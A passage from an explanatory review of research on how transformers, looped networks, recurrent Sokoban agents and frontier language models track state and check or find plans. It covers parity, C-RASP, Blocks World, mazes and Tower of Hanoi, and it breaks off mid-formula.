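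Liu and colleagues trained transformers on strings of 40 symbols in which 1s and 0s were equally likely, then tested them on strings of the same length in which the probability of a 1 ranged from 5% to 95%. Accuracy fell sharply as this probability moved away from 50%. At 95%, about 19 in 20 test strings contain at least 36 ones, compared with about one in 11 million training strings.

Accuracy was also lower for counts that were rarer in training. The network did worse on low counts than on high ones, even though every training string starts with low counts. Liu and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to associate low counts only with early positions. Randomly shifting the position numbers during training greatly improved accuracy on low counts, which supports this explanation.

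A valid shortcut for parity therefore exists in theory, but the network learned only the part of it needed for typical strings. On unusual strings, this partial shortcut fails just as a spurious one does.

Longer strings caused the same kind of failure. In tests on strings of up to 128 symbols, accuracy dropped sharply beyond the training length of 40. Randomly shifting positions and removing position information each helped, but neither fixed the problem completely. An LSTM, a recurrent network that updates one stored state after each symbol, was perfect in all these tests. It only has to learn how a symbol changes the current state, which is the same rule at every length and for every count. But it needs T sequential steps to process a string of T symbols.

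Liu and colleagues also got a transformer to work this way. They trained it on strings with the correct state written after each symbol, and at test time it wrote each state itself before reading the next symbol. This supervision alone did not improve accuracy on longer strings, because the network could keep counting without using the written states. They then added a recency bias, which makes attention favour nearby tokens. The network needs only the current symbol and the last written state. With both changes, it was as accurate as the LSTM on longer strings and on strings with unusual counts, but it no longer used a shortcut, since it ran once per symbol.

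### What followed

The 2022 experiments used small transformers trained from scratch, and Liu and colleagues examined only a few of them internally. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) looked inside transformers that track rearrangements, including language models they fine-tuned for the task, and found two mechanisms. One combines neighbouring stretches of the sequence, as in the corridor table. The other first works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which halves the possible arrangements (from 120 to 60 for five items), and then narrows these down in a similar way. Which mechanism a network learned depended largely on chance and sometimes made a large difference on long sequences. Li and colleagues found no evidence that any network replayed the moves one by one.

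The failures on new lengths may start with how networks learn the lengths they are trained on. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) measured how many training examples networks need before they can add numbers and take the remainder. Recurrent networks used what they learned at one length to improve at others. Transformers carried over little or nothing between lengths, and sometimes training on one length even made another harder. They seem to learn a separate solution for each length, so there is no reason to expect a good one for a length they have never seen.

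### A language for counting

By 2026, researchers could predict fairly well on which of these tasks a transformer would generalise to longer inputs. They do this with C-RASP, a small programming language that describes what transformers can do by counting. A C-RASP program can count the earlier positions that meet a condition, add and subtract such counts, compare them, and use the results as new conditions. For example, it can check whether a string has more 1s than 0s. Under an idealised model of training, transformers provably generalise to longer inputs on any task that has a C-RASP program, and in practice they usually fail to generalise on tasks without one.

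No C-RASP program can compute parity, because the language can compare counts but cannot take remainders of counts that grow without limit. C-RASP also cannot express the flip-flop, a memory cell that keeps its value until a symbol overwrites it. Liu and colleagues built their constant-depth shortcuts from these two kinds of component, so a shortcut that is exact at any one length may still be a poor candidate for learning across lengths.

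Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, found an efficient test for whether a C-RASP program can track a given finite automaton. They applied it to 125 automata, trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect on tasks that have a C-RASP program, and usually collapsed soon after the training length on the others. These results come from the best successful runs for each automaton, so they show what training can achieve but not how reliably.

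### Checking a plan by counting

A plan is also a string of symbols that change a state. In *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) study networks that receive an initial state, a plan and a goal, and decide whether the plan works. A plan works if each action's conditions are true when the action is taken and the goal is true at the end.

One of their examples has bags and coloured balls. One action adds a ball of some colour to a bag, and another removes all balls of that colour from it. In the strict version, a plan may add a colour only if the bag does not contain it and remove it only if the bag does. Starting with an empty bag, take this plan:

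add red, remove red, add red

The sequence adds red twice and removes it once, a difference of 1, so the bag contains red. In the strict version, additions and removals must alternate, so the difference is always 1 when red is in the bag and 0 when it is not.

The loose version allows redundant actions, which change nothing. Now a plan can also be:

add red, add red, remove red

This sequence also has two additions and one removal, but the bag ends up without red. The totals are no longer enough, so the checker has to find the last action that affected red in this bag. This is the flip-flop again, with "add" and "remove" as the symbols that overwrite the memory cell.

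Sarrof and colleagues call a domain well-formed if every effect an action lists changes the state whenever the action happens. In such a domain, each fact alternates between true and false. If true counts as 1 and false as 0, a fact's current value is its starting value plus the number of times it has been added, minus the number of times it has been deleted. Counting is even easier in a delete-free domain, where actions never make a fact false. A fact is then true if it was true at the start or at least one action has added it.

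STRIPS, the standard formalism for planning, allows actions to have effects that change nothing. Sarrof and colleagues prove that some STRIPS domains therefore have no counting program for checking plans. The Blocks World with a hand, however, is well-formed, meaning that every effect changes something. For example, lifting C off B makes B clear, and B cannot have been clear before because C was on it. Sarrof and colleagues judged seven of the ten domains in a 2023 planning competition to be well-formed.

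A different form of attention, called stick-breaking attention, can find the last relevant action directly. It works backwards through the earlier actions and gives each one only the weight that later relevant actions have left over. In the loose plan above, "remove red" gets all the weight, leaving none for the two additions. In *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner, 2025), transformers with this attention generalised to long action sequences in five planning domains, while those with standard attention did not. Each domain kept the same set of possible actions, so these tests did not add new objects.

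### Programs for objects without fixed names

C-RASP assumes a fixed set of symbols, but a plan with more objects contains more names. Sarrof and colleagues extend the language to C\*-RASP, which separates the names of actions and predicates from the names of objects. A C\*-RASP program can check whether a token is the action "pick", but it can only compare object names with one another, so it cannot check whether a token is "ball 7".

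Suppose the plan includes pick(b, r, g), where a robot picks up ball b in room r with gripper g. The ball must be in that room, so the program looks for at(b, r) in the initial state by checking that the first two names after "pick" match the two names after "at", in order. The same kind of matching lets it count the actions that added or deleted that fact. Because these comparisons aren't tied to particular objects, one program of fixed length works for any number of objects.

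The accompanying theorem covers longer plans and more objects at once. Under this theorem, if a task has a C\*-RASP program, an idealised training procedure will eventually give correct answers on inputs twice as long as those used in training. The argument resembles that for Luo and colleagues' theorem about relational networks, and both require correct answers on every input up to the training length.

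### More objects and longer plans

Sarrof and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers on plans of 11 to 100 actions and tested them on plans of 101 to 200. Half the plans were valid, so guessing would score 50%. The researchers drew object names at random from a pool large enough for the biggest problems. The test problems could therefore contain more objects at once, but every name in them could have appeared in training.

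In the main tests, larger problems had both longer plans and more objects. Further tests with the coloured balls separated plan length from the number of objects. By the paper's formula, training problems with 100 actions had about 10 objects, counting bags and colours.

| Actions in the plan | Objects | Strict version | Loose version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 | 100.0% | 80.2% |
| 100 | 14 | 100.0% | 71.7% |
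| 100 | 15 | 99.5% | 66.6% |
| 141–160 | 15 | 99.9% | 67.1% |
| 161–180 | 15 | 99.8% | 67.0% |
| 181–200 | 15 | 99.3% | 63.5% |

Both versions were nearly perfect at the training sizes, so the loose version's problem is generalisation. Adding objects hurt it much more than lengthening the plan did. The distance to the last relevant action may explain this. Ten objects can make 25 pairs of a bag and a colour, so the last action on a given pair is typically about 25 actions back. Fifteen objects can make 56 pairs, which roughly doubles that distance, but a longer plan with the same objects hardly changes it. Sarrof and colleagues did not test this explanation.

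In Heavy Grippers, the other domain with a growing number of objects, a robot moves balls between rooms, and some balls are so heavy that lifting them drains its battery. The well-formed version stayed above 98% in every test. The delete-free version fell to 90% on plans of 180 to 199 actions with 140 objects, even though it has the simpler counting rule. The tests with more objects are less informative here because, according to the formula for generating problems, training plans of 100 actions already involved up to about 129 objects, and the largest test group had 121 to 140.

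### Lights Out in two versions

Lights Out is a puzzle on a five-by-five grid of lights. Pressing a light switches it and its direct neighbours, and the goal is to turn all the lights off. The compact version has one kind of action, "press", whose effects depend on which lights are on. A light's final state depends on whether the plan presses it and its neighbours an odd or even number of times in total, so checking a plan means computing parity.

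Transformers did no better than guessing on this version, even on plans of the training length. The 2022 transformers learned parity at their training length, but they received the correct state after every symbol, while the plan-checking transformers received only one label for the whole plan. Ebrahimi and colleagues also found that without intermediate answers, transformers learned only the smallest cases.

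Sarrof and colleagues then rewrote the puzzle as a well-formed domain, with a separate action for each light and each possible combination of its own and its neighbours' states. Each of the 4 corner lights affects three lights, including itself, so it needs 8 actions. The 12 other edge lights need 16 each and the 9 inner lights need 32 each, for a total of 512. With this version, the transformers were almost perfect on plans of up to 200 actions.

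The puzzle is the same, but the plan now contains much more information. To name the right action, whoever writes the plan must know the state of up to five lights before each press. The checker used to work this out, but now the input supplies the result. Including "above" in the state similarly removes the need to follow the chain of "on" links.

The result does not prove that the network learned to count, either, because the name of the last action is enough to tell whether a plan in the test is valid, however long the plan is. Sarrof and colleagues made each invalid plan by replacing the last action of a valid one with another possible action. The last press of a valid plan must affect only lights that are on, since all of them must be off afterwards. The replacement always affects at least one light that is off, because the only lights still on are those the original press would have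 switched off, and no other press affects only lights from that group. A network that checked only the last action would wrongly accept a plan that left a light on early and then ended with a suitable press elsewhere. Sarrof and colleagues do not report whether their networks did this.

### A checker does not choose actions

Checking a plan is much easier than finding one. An ordinary program can check a STRIPS plan in polynomial time, while deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete, as is solving Sokoban. Sarrof and colleagues caution that such complexity results do not directly predict how well transformers perform, and that their own results do not extend easily to finding plans. Their proofs also use plans that go in circles, which a good planner would avoid.

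A checker can verify a plan for clearing block A at the bottom of a tall tower without using the relation "above". The conditions of each action depend only on the blocks involved and the hand, and the goal requires only that A be clear at the end. A plan that takes apart every other tower first is therefore as valid as one that starts with A's tower. To avoid those useless moves, a policy has to identify the tower containing A before its first action, when there is no plan yet to count over.

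## Mazes and Sokoban, where one layer is repeated for longer

A policy that has to find A's tower before its first move can also run for longer before it answers. Mao and colleagues did this in Blocks World and Logistics, choosing the number of layers by hand. Other researchers have repeated the same layers hundreds or thousands of times in mazes and Sokoban. These networks were not given an equivalent of "above", so the extra computation that larger problems need had to come from more repetitions.

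### A looped network in a maze

Repetition suits mazes without loops because a program can solve them by applying the same rule to every cell in every round. In each round, the program closes every cell that has only one open neighbour, except the start and the goal. In the small maze from the section on right turns, with the start in cell 6 and the goal in cell 1, the first round closes the dead ends at cells 3 and 5, which leaves the path 6, 4, 2, 1. A dead end ten cells long takes ten rounds to close. Once only the path is left, further rounds change nothing.

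In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) tested whether a looped network can learn a repeatable rule of this kind from solved mazes. The network receives a picture of a maze and must mark the pixels on the path from start to goal. Its first layer turns the picture into features, a block of four layers then repeats, and three final layers turn the features into an answer. The layers are convolutional, so each one updates a pixel using only that pixel and its immediate neighbours. The same weights apply everywhere in the picture, so the network accepts mazes of any size.

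The training set had 50,000 mazes of 9 × 9, and the test set had 10,000 mazes of 13 × 13. A maze counted as solved only if every pixel was right. Networks trained with 20 rounds solved about half of the larger mazes when run for 20 rounds and more than 70% when run for 25. An ordinary network has separate weights in each layer, so it has no block to repeat. At the same depth of 44 layers, it solved 22.5% of the larger mazes, compared with 29.7% for the looped network.

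The answer after each round shows the network narrowing down the path. In one maze, a network trained with six rounds had found two routes from one end by round 4. By round 7 it had removed the wrong route and its answer was correct, but by round 9 a few pixels had changed and the answer was wrong again.

### Running for too long

Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, call this failure overthinking. On 13 × 13 mazes, the older network's accuracy peaked after about 40 rounds and then collapsed. This kind of network receives the picture only at the start, so its features have to hold both the maze and the partial answer, and every round can distort them. Training also scored the answer after a fixed number of rounds, so the network did not have to keep the answer correct after that.

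Bansal and colleagues made two changes. The first, which they call recall, gives the network the original picture in every round, along with the features from the previous round, and adds one layer to the repeated block.

The other change is to the training. The program runs the network for a random number of rounds and uses the resulting features as a new starting point. It then runs the network for another random number of rounds, scores the answer, and adjusts the weights based only on these later rounds. The two runs total at most 30 rounds. The network therefore has to learn to improve whatever partial answer it receives, rather than a rule that works only in, say, the fifth round.

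They tested the two changes separately, training on 9 × 9 mazes and on 32-bit strings of 1s and 0s. The string task is the light switch problem from the previous section, where the network has to report after every symbol whether the number of 1s so far is odd. The table gives the accuracy at the best number of rounds.

| Recall | Random starting rounds | 13 × 13 mazes | 59 × 59 mazes | 48 bits | 512 bits |
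|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 85.6% | 0% | 94.6% | 0% |
| No | Yes | 86.1% | 0% | 97.7% | 11.3% |
| Yes | No | 99.9% | 82.7% | over 99.9% | 96.2% |
| Yes | Yes | 99.9% | 97.3% | over 99.9% | 97.1% |

Recall makes a far larger difference than random starting rounds, which matter most on the 59 × 59 mazes, where they also make training runs much more consistent. These averages leave out runs that failed to reach 99% accuracy on the training problems, as about one in five of the maze networks with recall did.

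With both changes, networks could run for longer without losing the answer. Bansal and colleagues ran networks on one maze for 50 rounds, then replaced their features with those from a different maze. Networks with recall still solved nearly all of the original mazes, while those without recall solved none. The features of the networks with recall also changed less and less from round to round, as expected if a network has reached an answer and is keeping it.

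The same networks solved 74 of 100 mazes of size 201 × 201. In another 20, they got only one of 166,464 pixels wrong. One network solved an 801 × 801 maze in 20,000 rounds, or about 100,000 layers.

When Bansal and colleagues penalised slow solutions in the training score, the networks generalised less well to larger mazes. The networks still solved 93.8% of 33 × 33 mazes but none of the 59 × 59 mazes.

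Longer runs helped much less in chess, where the networks had to find the best move in a puzzle. They trained on the 600,000 easiest puzzles. On the next 100,000, the two changes raised accuracy from 78.8% to 82.7%. On much harder puzzles, accuracy levelled off and more rounds did not raise it. Harder chess puzzles may need knowledge that the networks cannot learn from easy ones, whereas a larger maze needs only more of the same steps.

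### How many rounds a larger problem needs

These networks could not use the doubling method, which would cover 512 bits in nine rounds, because a convolutional layer combines only neighbouring positions. A looped network without that limit could in principle use it. With recall, information can move at most five positions per round. The last answer in a 512-bit string depends on the first bit, 511 positions away, so the network needs about 100 rounds whatever its weights are.

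The trained networks were somewhat slower than that. With both changes, accuracy peaked at round 26 for 48-bit strings and at round 237 for 512-bit strings. The number of rounds grew roughly in proportion to length, increasing about ninefold for strings about eleven times as long.

Two further observations suggest that the networks pass a running result along the string at a steady speed. Schwarzschild and colleagues saw the answers for early bits settle first and those for late bits last. Bansal and colleagues flipped one input bit after a network had finished a string. The time the network took to correct its answers fell steadily as the flipped bit moved towards the end of the string, where fewer answers depend on it.

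This makes the looped network slower than the transformers that learned to double, but better suited to longer problems. It needs to learn only how one stretch of the string affects the next, whereas the transformers that Liu and colleagues trained learned a table of counts.

For mazes, the number of rounds is harder to measure because accuracy barely changes once the network has solved most of them. On 13 × 13 mazes, the networks with both changes took 22 rounds on average. Bansal and colleagues allowed 2,000 rounds for a 201 × 201 maze and 20,000 for an 801 × 801 maze, which is ten times as many rounds for about four times the width. The length of a winding path can grow with a maze's area, and the larger maze had about sixteen times the area.

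It is less clear which rule the maze networks repeat. Schwarzschild and colleagues generated mazes without loops, so a network could solve all of them by closing dead ends. In a maze with loops, this rule would leave every loop open and fail to choose between two routes. Testing on larger mazes without loops would never reveal this failure, just as testing on taller single towers never reveals the spurious rule for finding the block above A. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2024 argument by Knutson and colleagues that networks of this kind generalise poorly and fail to implement correct algorithms.

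### Nested loops and a learned stopping rule

Training a network with many rounds takes a lot of memory. The training program works backwards through the rounds to find how each weight affected the error, so it has to store every round's results. Salvatori, Forasassi and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Recursive Message Passing*, avoid most of this memory use in a graph network with only tens of thousands of weights. In their maze network, each cell is an object that exchanges messages with its neighbours.

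The computation has three nested loops. In the innermost loop, the cells exchange messages for 12 rounds while the current answer stays fixed. The network then updates the answer and starts another 12 rounds. After 12 cycles, or 144 rounds, the training program scores the answer and adjusts the weights. It then continues from the same features, up to 32 times on one maze.

The program backpropagates through only the last 24 of every 144 rounds and treats everything before them as fixed. It also feeds the maze back into the network in every round. These are variants of Bansal and colleagues' two remedies.

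The network also learns when to stop. Each cell produces a score for how likely its part of the answer is to be right, and the network stops only when every score is high enough.

The network solved 99.9% of 30 × 30 mazes with paths of 100 to 140 cells, stopping after about 200 rounds on average. This fits a rule that advances one cell per round, although the network can stop only after a multiple of 144 rounds, so this average is rough.

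When Salvatori and colleagues let the network run for 2,048 blocks of rounds, the same weights solved 81% of 90 × 90 mazes and 47% of 120 × 120 mazes. If each block had 144 rounds, that is about 295,000 rounds, or 20 for every cell in the largest mazes, so the failures were probably not due to a lack of rounds. The stopping rule transferred worse than the rest of the network. When it set the length of the run, accuracy on larger mazes was far lower than with the fixed number of rounds, so a person still had to choose that number.

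Salvatori and colleagues found that shortening the backward pass also reduced the share of Sudoku boards a network solved. With 27 rounds per block, the network solved 16% of boards when the backward pass covered 3 rounds, 25% with 9, 41% with 18 and 87% with all 27. Networks trained with a longer backward pass also gained more from additional rounds at test time, which are needed for larger problems. How long the backward pass must be depends on how far information has to travel between cells. Connecting cells through a shared object for each row or column makes the network easier to apply to larger boards, but it doubles this distance.

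### Larger boards and harder formulas

The N-Queens puzzle is to place N queens on an N × N board so that no two share a row, column or diagonal. Salvatori and colleagues trained their model on 10 × 10 boards with one to three queens already in place. The best version solved 63% of 16 × 16 boards, though results varied widely between training runs. An older looped graph network, trained by backpropagating through all 128 rounds, solved 26%.

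Here, any two cells are at most four rounds apart on a board of any size, because each row, column and diagonal has its own object in the graph. The additional rounds must therefore serve some kind of trial and error rather than carry information further. When Salvatori and colleagues added random noise to many runs and used an outside program to pick out a correct board, they solved nearly all boards up to 20 × 20. The network's own stopping score could not reliably identify the correct boards.

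Transfer was weakest for logic formulas. The task is to assign true or false to each variable so that every clause holds. In a 3-SAT formula, each clause specifies a value for each of three variables and holds if at least one of them has that value. The networks trained on formulas with 40 to 200 variables, and the harder test formulas had 200 to 300.

| Method | 3-SAT, 40–200 variables | 3-SAT, 200–300 variables |
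|---|---|---|
| NeuroSAT, an earlier graph network | 41.6% | 11.3% |
| One run | 42.8% | 17.7% |
| Best of 64 noisy runs | 63.2% | 44.8% |
| With a record of fixed values | 76.1% | 29.5% |

The version in the last row keeps a list of the variables it has fixed, checks the clauses as it goes, and starts again if the fixed values conflict. It did best at the training sizes but fell behind the noisy runs on larger formulas. No known method solves every such formula in polynomial time, so repeating a learned rule a few times as often when the formula doubles in size may not be enough.

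### A Sokoban agent that stores its plan

The maze networks return the whole path at once. In Sokoban, the player chooses one action at a time, and a single bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a Sokoban agent with three recurrent convolutional layers. The agent runs through the three layers three times before each action, so it applies nine layers in sequence. It learned from rewards alone, without a model of the game or a search program.

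Unlike an ordinary learned policy, the agent also keeps its features from one action to the next, so it can spread a long computation over several moves. After a billion steps of training on 10 × 10 levels with four boxes, it solved 99% of new levels. A large network without recurrence solved 96%, as did a graph network in *Symbolic Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Graph Neural Networks* (2020). That paper suggests that the recurrent agent did better because it could store intermediate results between steps.

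In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for a plan inside such an agent. They trained linear classifiers, called probes, to predict from the agent's features whether the agent would later push a box off each square, and in which direction. The probes did this far better than similar classifiers that received only the level. Across the whole board, their predictions form routes from boxes to targets.

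The agent builds its routes over several rounds. It extends them forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, for several boxes at once, and sometimes abandons a route that turns out to be blocked. When Bush and colleagues gave the agent 15 extra rounds by making it wait five steps before acting, the predicted routes became steadily more accurate.

To check that the agent uses these routes, they built levels with a short route and a long one and edited the features to favour the long one. The agent then walked the long way in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they edited, and pushed a box the long way in 56% to 81%. Random edits of the same size succeeded in at most 34% of cases.

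### One square at a time

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced how the weights build these routes. The agent has separate feature maps for the four directions. A high value on a square in the "right" map means a box on that square will go right. Some weights copy a high value to the next square in the same direction, which makes the route one square longer. Weaker weights start a turn, so routes tend to go straight until something blocks them.

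Walls produce negative values, which spread back along the route and erase its last part, allowing another route to replace it. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the values at one wall positive instead, the agent planned a route straight through it. If two routes start from the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other. The agent usually prefers the shorter route, but only because its two ends meet sooner.

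This is direct evidence that the repeated layers carry out one step at a time. With three layers per round, a route can grow by about three squares per round at each end. Working from both ends roughly halves the number of rounds, which still grows in proportion to the length of the route.

Researchers have disagreed about whether this amounts to search. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues thought, with low confidence, that the agent does not compare several plans before choosing one. They had found no stored value for each plan, and the waiting time a level required was unrelated to the number of states a standard search program had to examine. The 2025 analysis found that competing routes are active at the same time, and identified the weights that determine which one is selected. This is closer to search, but the agent compares the strengths of the routes, not their predicted rewards.

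### What waiting adds

In the 2024 experiments, six waiting steps at the start of a level raised the agent's success rate by 4.7%, and the benefit shrank slightly beyond 16 steps. Waiting helped most on levels with long solutions. On levels that the agent solved only after waiting, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it did not wait. The additional rounds of computation let it complete a longer plan before making a push it could not undo.

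The agent had also learned to gain some of this time for itself by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduced its reward. Most of these circles began in the first five steps of a level, when its plan was still poor. During a circle, the plan grew by about 2.0 squares per step, compared with 1.4 at similar points in other levels. Forcing the agent to wait six steps before moving removed about 75% of the early circles. When Taufeeque and colleagues trained agents with a smaller penalty for standing still, those agents stood still instead of walking some of the circles.

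The network therefore learned to roughly match the number of rounds to the difficulty of the level, which Mao and colleagues had to do by hand. But waiting was of limited use on levels much larger than those in training.

### Longer routes

The agent's final layers accept only 10 × 10 levels. To test it on larger ones, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced these layers with a small set of probes that chose the same action as the original network about 78% of the time. On a collection of levels made for human players, this version solved 221 of 486 levels no larger than 10 × 10 and 64 of 484 levels larger in both dimensions. Some of the levels it solved had more boxes than the training levels and three to four times the area. The replacement layers probably account for some of the failures, and larger levels are also harder for reasons other than their longer routes.

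Taufeeque and colleagues used a simpler test to isolate the effect of route length. In each level, a single long corridor zigzags across the board, so the agent has only one route to find. The agent solved every level up to 15 × 15 but none at 16 × 16 or larger, however many waiting steps it had.

The analysis of the weights suggests why more rounds did not help. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues made the weights that extend routes 1.2 times as strong, without further training. The agent then solved the 16 × 16 level and similar ones up to 25 × 25. With a factor of 1.4, it solved a 40 × 40 level. The original agent had learned a rule that can extend a route to any length, but the signal apparently became too weak to hold a very long route together. The training levels had only 8 × 8 squares inside their walls, so a stronger signal would have helped little during training.

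## Language models that write out each step

The signal that extended the Sokoban agent's routes seems to have faded over long distances. A language model can instead write each intermediate result as text, which does not fade. Like other transformers, it has a fixed number of layers, but it runs them again for each token it writes and adds that token to the input for the next pass. A model with 60 layers that writes 1,000 tokens before answering can therefore apply up to 60,000 layers in sequence.

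Suppose A is at the bottom of a tower of fifty blocks, and a model has to find the block at the top. It can write that B is on A, then that C is on B, and so on for 49 lines, until it reaches a block with nothing on it. Each line takes one lookup in the list of "on" facts, which a few layers can do. If every line is right, the model needs neither "above" nor the doubling method. *Planning with Transformers* (Futuhi and Sturtevant, 2026) reviews proofs that transformers with enough room to write and reread can in principle carry out any computation.

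Writing out each step helps only if the text records what the next step needs. A bare list of actions does not record where the blocks are, so a model has to work this out again before each action. *On Sample-Efficient Generalized Planning via Learned Transition Models* (Gupta, Pallagani and colleagues, 2026) compares planners trained on about 4 to 7 blocks and tested on 9 to 17. Of three transformers that write only actions, two solved none of the larger problems and one solved 13%. A much smaller model that predicts each next state solved 50% after training on nine problems.

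But that model had other advantages. An ordinary program kept track of the true state and allowed only legal moves, and the input summarised the relations between blocks in a form that works for any number of blocks. When Gupta and colleagues replaced this summary with a fixed slot for each object, the success rate fell to zero. The graph network that Ståhlberg and colleagues trained on the same range of sizes solved all 20 of its test problems.

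### Worked examples and taller stacks

In 2024, language models could not reliably repeat even a simple step. In *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) gave GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus problems in which every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack. The model has to find the bottom block, then keep adding whichever block goes on the last one. Each choice takes one lookup in the goal, however tall the stack is. The prompts included worked examples with stacks of two and three blocks, and the test stacks had 3 to 20 blocks.

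GPT-4 solved 4% of 261 such problems without examples. It solved 51% with examples of the general method, which takes all the stacks apart first, and 59% with examples written for this exact task. But accuracy fell steeply as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples, and no prompt prevented this. Stechly and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns in the examples rather than learning the procedure.

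Developers then used reinforcement learning to train models that write long reasoning before they answer. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested several of these models on four puzzles, including Blocks World and Tower of Hanoi, increasing the size of each puzzle. In Tower of Hanoi, n disks of different sizes form a stack on one of three pegs. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

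Each model had 25 attempts at every size and could write up to 64,000 tokens. On small puzzles, versions of the same models without the long reasoning did as well or better. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds solved none of the large ones. Near the size where they stopped solving any, the reasoning models began to write less as the puzzles grew, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm did not help.

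*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, objects that the tests didn't separate the ability to reason from the ability to produce long outputs, and that some of the puzzles had no solution. The second objection doesn't affect the results for Blocks World or Tower of Hanoi, which have a solution at every size.

The first objection matters most for Tower of Hanoi. If each move takes ten tokens, a 64,000-token limit fits the 4,095 moves that 12 disks need, but not the 8,191 that 13 need. Yet Shojaee and colleagues report that the models were well below their limit when accuracy collapsed. The reply argues that the models took the limit into account and stopped early. This explanation is less natural for Blocks World, where a plan needs only a few actions per block.

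### Small errors over many moves

A sudden collapse in accuracy does not show that a model is using the wrong method. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for Tower of Hanoi with n disks. If each move is right with probability p, the chance of a perfect solution is about p raised to the power 2ⁿ − 1. The table applies this formula to two values of p.

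| Disks | Moves | Success if 99.9% of moves are right | Success if 99.99% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 99% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | Almost 0% | 4% |

Utsho and colleagues tested a set of models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and found sharp collapses in performance on nine kinds of puzzle. They argue that a model following a real algorithm should get worse gradually, so a sharp collapse suggests that the model relies on heuristics. But their formula also predicts a sharp collapse for a model that always follows the right algorithm and makes one error per thousand moves. In the Tower of Hanoi, making errors ten times rarer would let the model handle only three or four more disks, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. In Blocks World, the same improvement would let it handle about ten times as many blocks.

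*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports a test that keeps the puzzle the same and varies only the length of the answer. Models had to write the first c moves for 10 disks, with the disk labels shuffled so that a memorised solution would not work. Accuracy collapsed as c increased, matching the pattern expected if small random errors accumulate.

### Frontier models on hundreds of blocks

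By 2026, language models could compete with dedicated planning programs without tools. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp gave each model one attempt at 45 new Blocks World problems (*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, 2025, updated 2026). They also tested the models on versions in which random strings replaced all the names.

| Model or planner | Solved with normal names | Solved with random strings |
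|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| GPT-5 | 21 of 45 | 12 of 45 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35 of 45 | 39 of 45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 of 45 | 31 of 45 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a competition-winning planner | 29 of 45 | 29 of 45 |

The problems had between 5 and 477 blocks, but Corrêa and colleagues do not report which sizes each model solved, so the results do not show that any model can solve problems with 477 blocks. The Gemini models' written reasoning often followed the familiar strategy of putting every block on the table first, which does not require "above". For comparison, the specialised policy with lookahead from Aichmüller and colleagues solved all 90 problems in the competition set that these 45 were modelled on.

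Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, varied the height of the towers between problems. Each problem had 12 towers of similar height, and Gemini 3 Pro had to reach one block. The input listed the "on" facts in shuffled order and did not include "above" facts.

| Height of the towers | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 8 to 153 blocks | 8 of 8 |
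| 168 to 313 blocks | 5 of 8 |
| 328 blocks or more | 0 of 32 |

Every successful plan was as short as possible. The longest had 619 actions and removed about 310 blocks, in a problem with roughly 3,700 blocks. To avoid useless moves, the model had to identify the right tower before its first action. A fixed number of layers cannot do this for towers of every height.

The extra computation seems to have gone into the text. Bohnet and colleagues measured about 47 tokens of reasoning per action across all successful plans, regardless of length. Summaries of this reasoning list the blocks above the target one after another. However, each link in the chain adds two actions to the plan, so a model that used its tokens only to draft the plan would show the same steady ratio, which weakens the ratio as evidence. Bohnet and colleagues leave open whether the model also represents the towers spatially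 in its internal vectors, which could make each lookup faster.

Many of the failures look like slips rather than a wrong method. Bohnet and colleagues list 20 failed plans for these towers, and 10 of them have the right number of actions. They also gave the model the same 48 problems as abstract graphs, without mentioning blocks. It solved 14 of the graph problems, including one that took 989 actions, compared with 13 of the block problems. It solved some problems in only one of the two versions.

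Even so, a constant error rate does not fit the Blocks World results. Five of the eight problems with 168 to 313 blocks were solved. From that, a constant error rate would predict six or seven successes among the 17 taller problems listed, but there were none. Errors may become more frequent as the text gets longer, though the sample is small.

On problems with two required blocks in each tower, Gemini 3 Pro found valid plans for 18 of 50, but only 5 of those plans were as short as possible. The others were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary. Newer models have since come out, so all these results probably understate what language models can now do without tools.

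### One instruction at a time

Futuhi and Sturtevant explain why errors might become more frequent in a long text. Attention divides a total weight of 1 among all the tokens. In their analysis, r relevant tokens each score higher than the irrelevant ones by a fixed amount Δ. After i irrelevant tokens, the relevant ones together receive a share of

r·e^Δ / (r·e^Δ + i)

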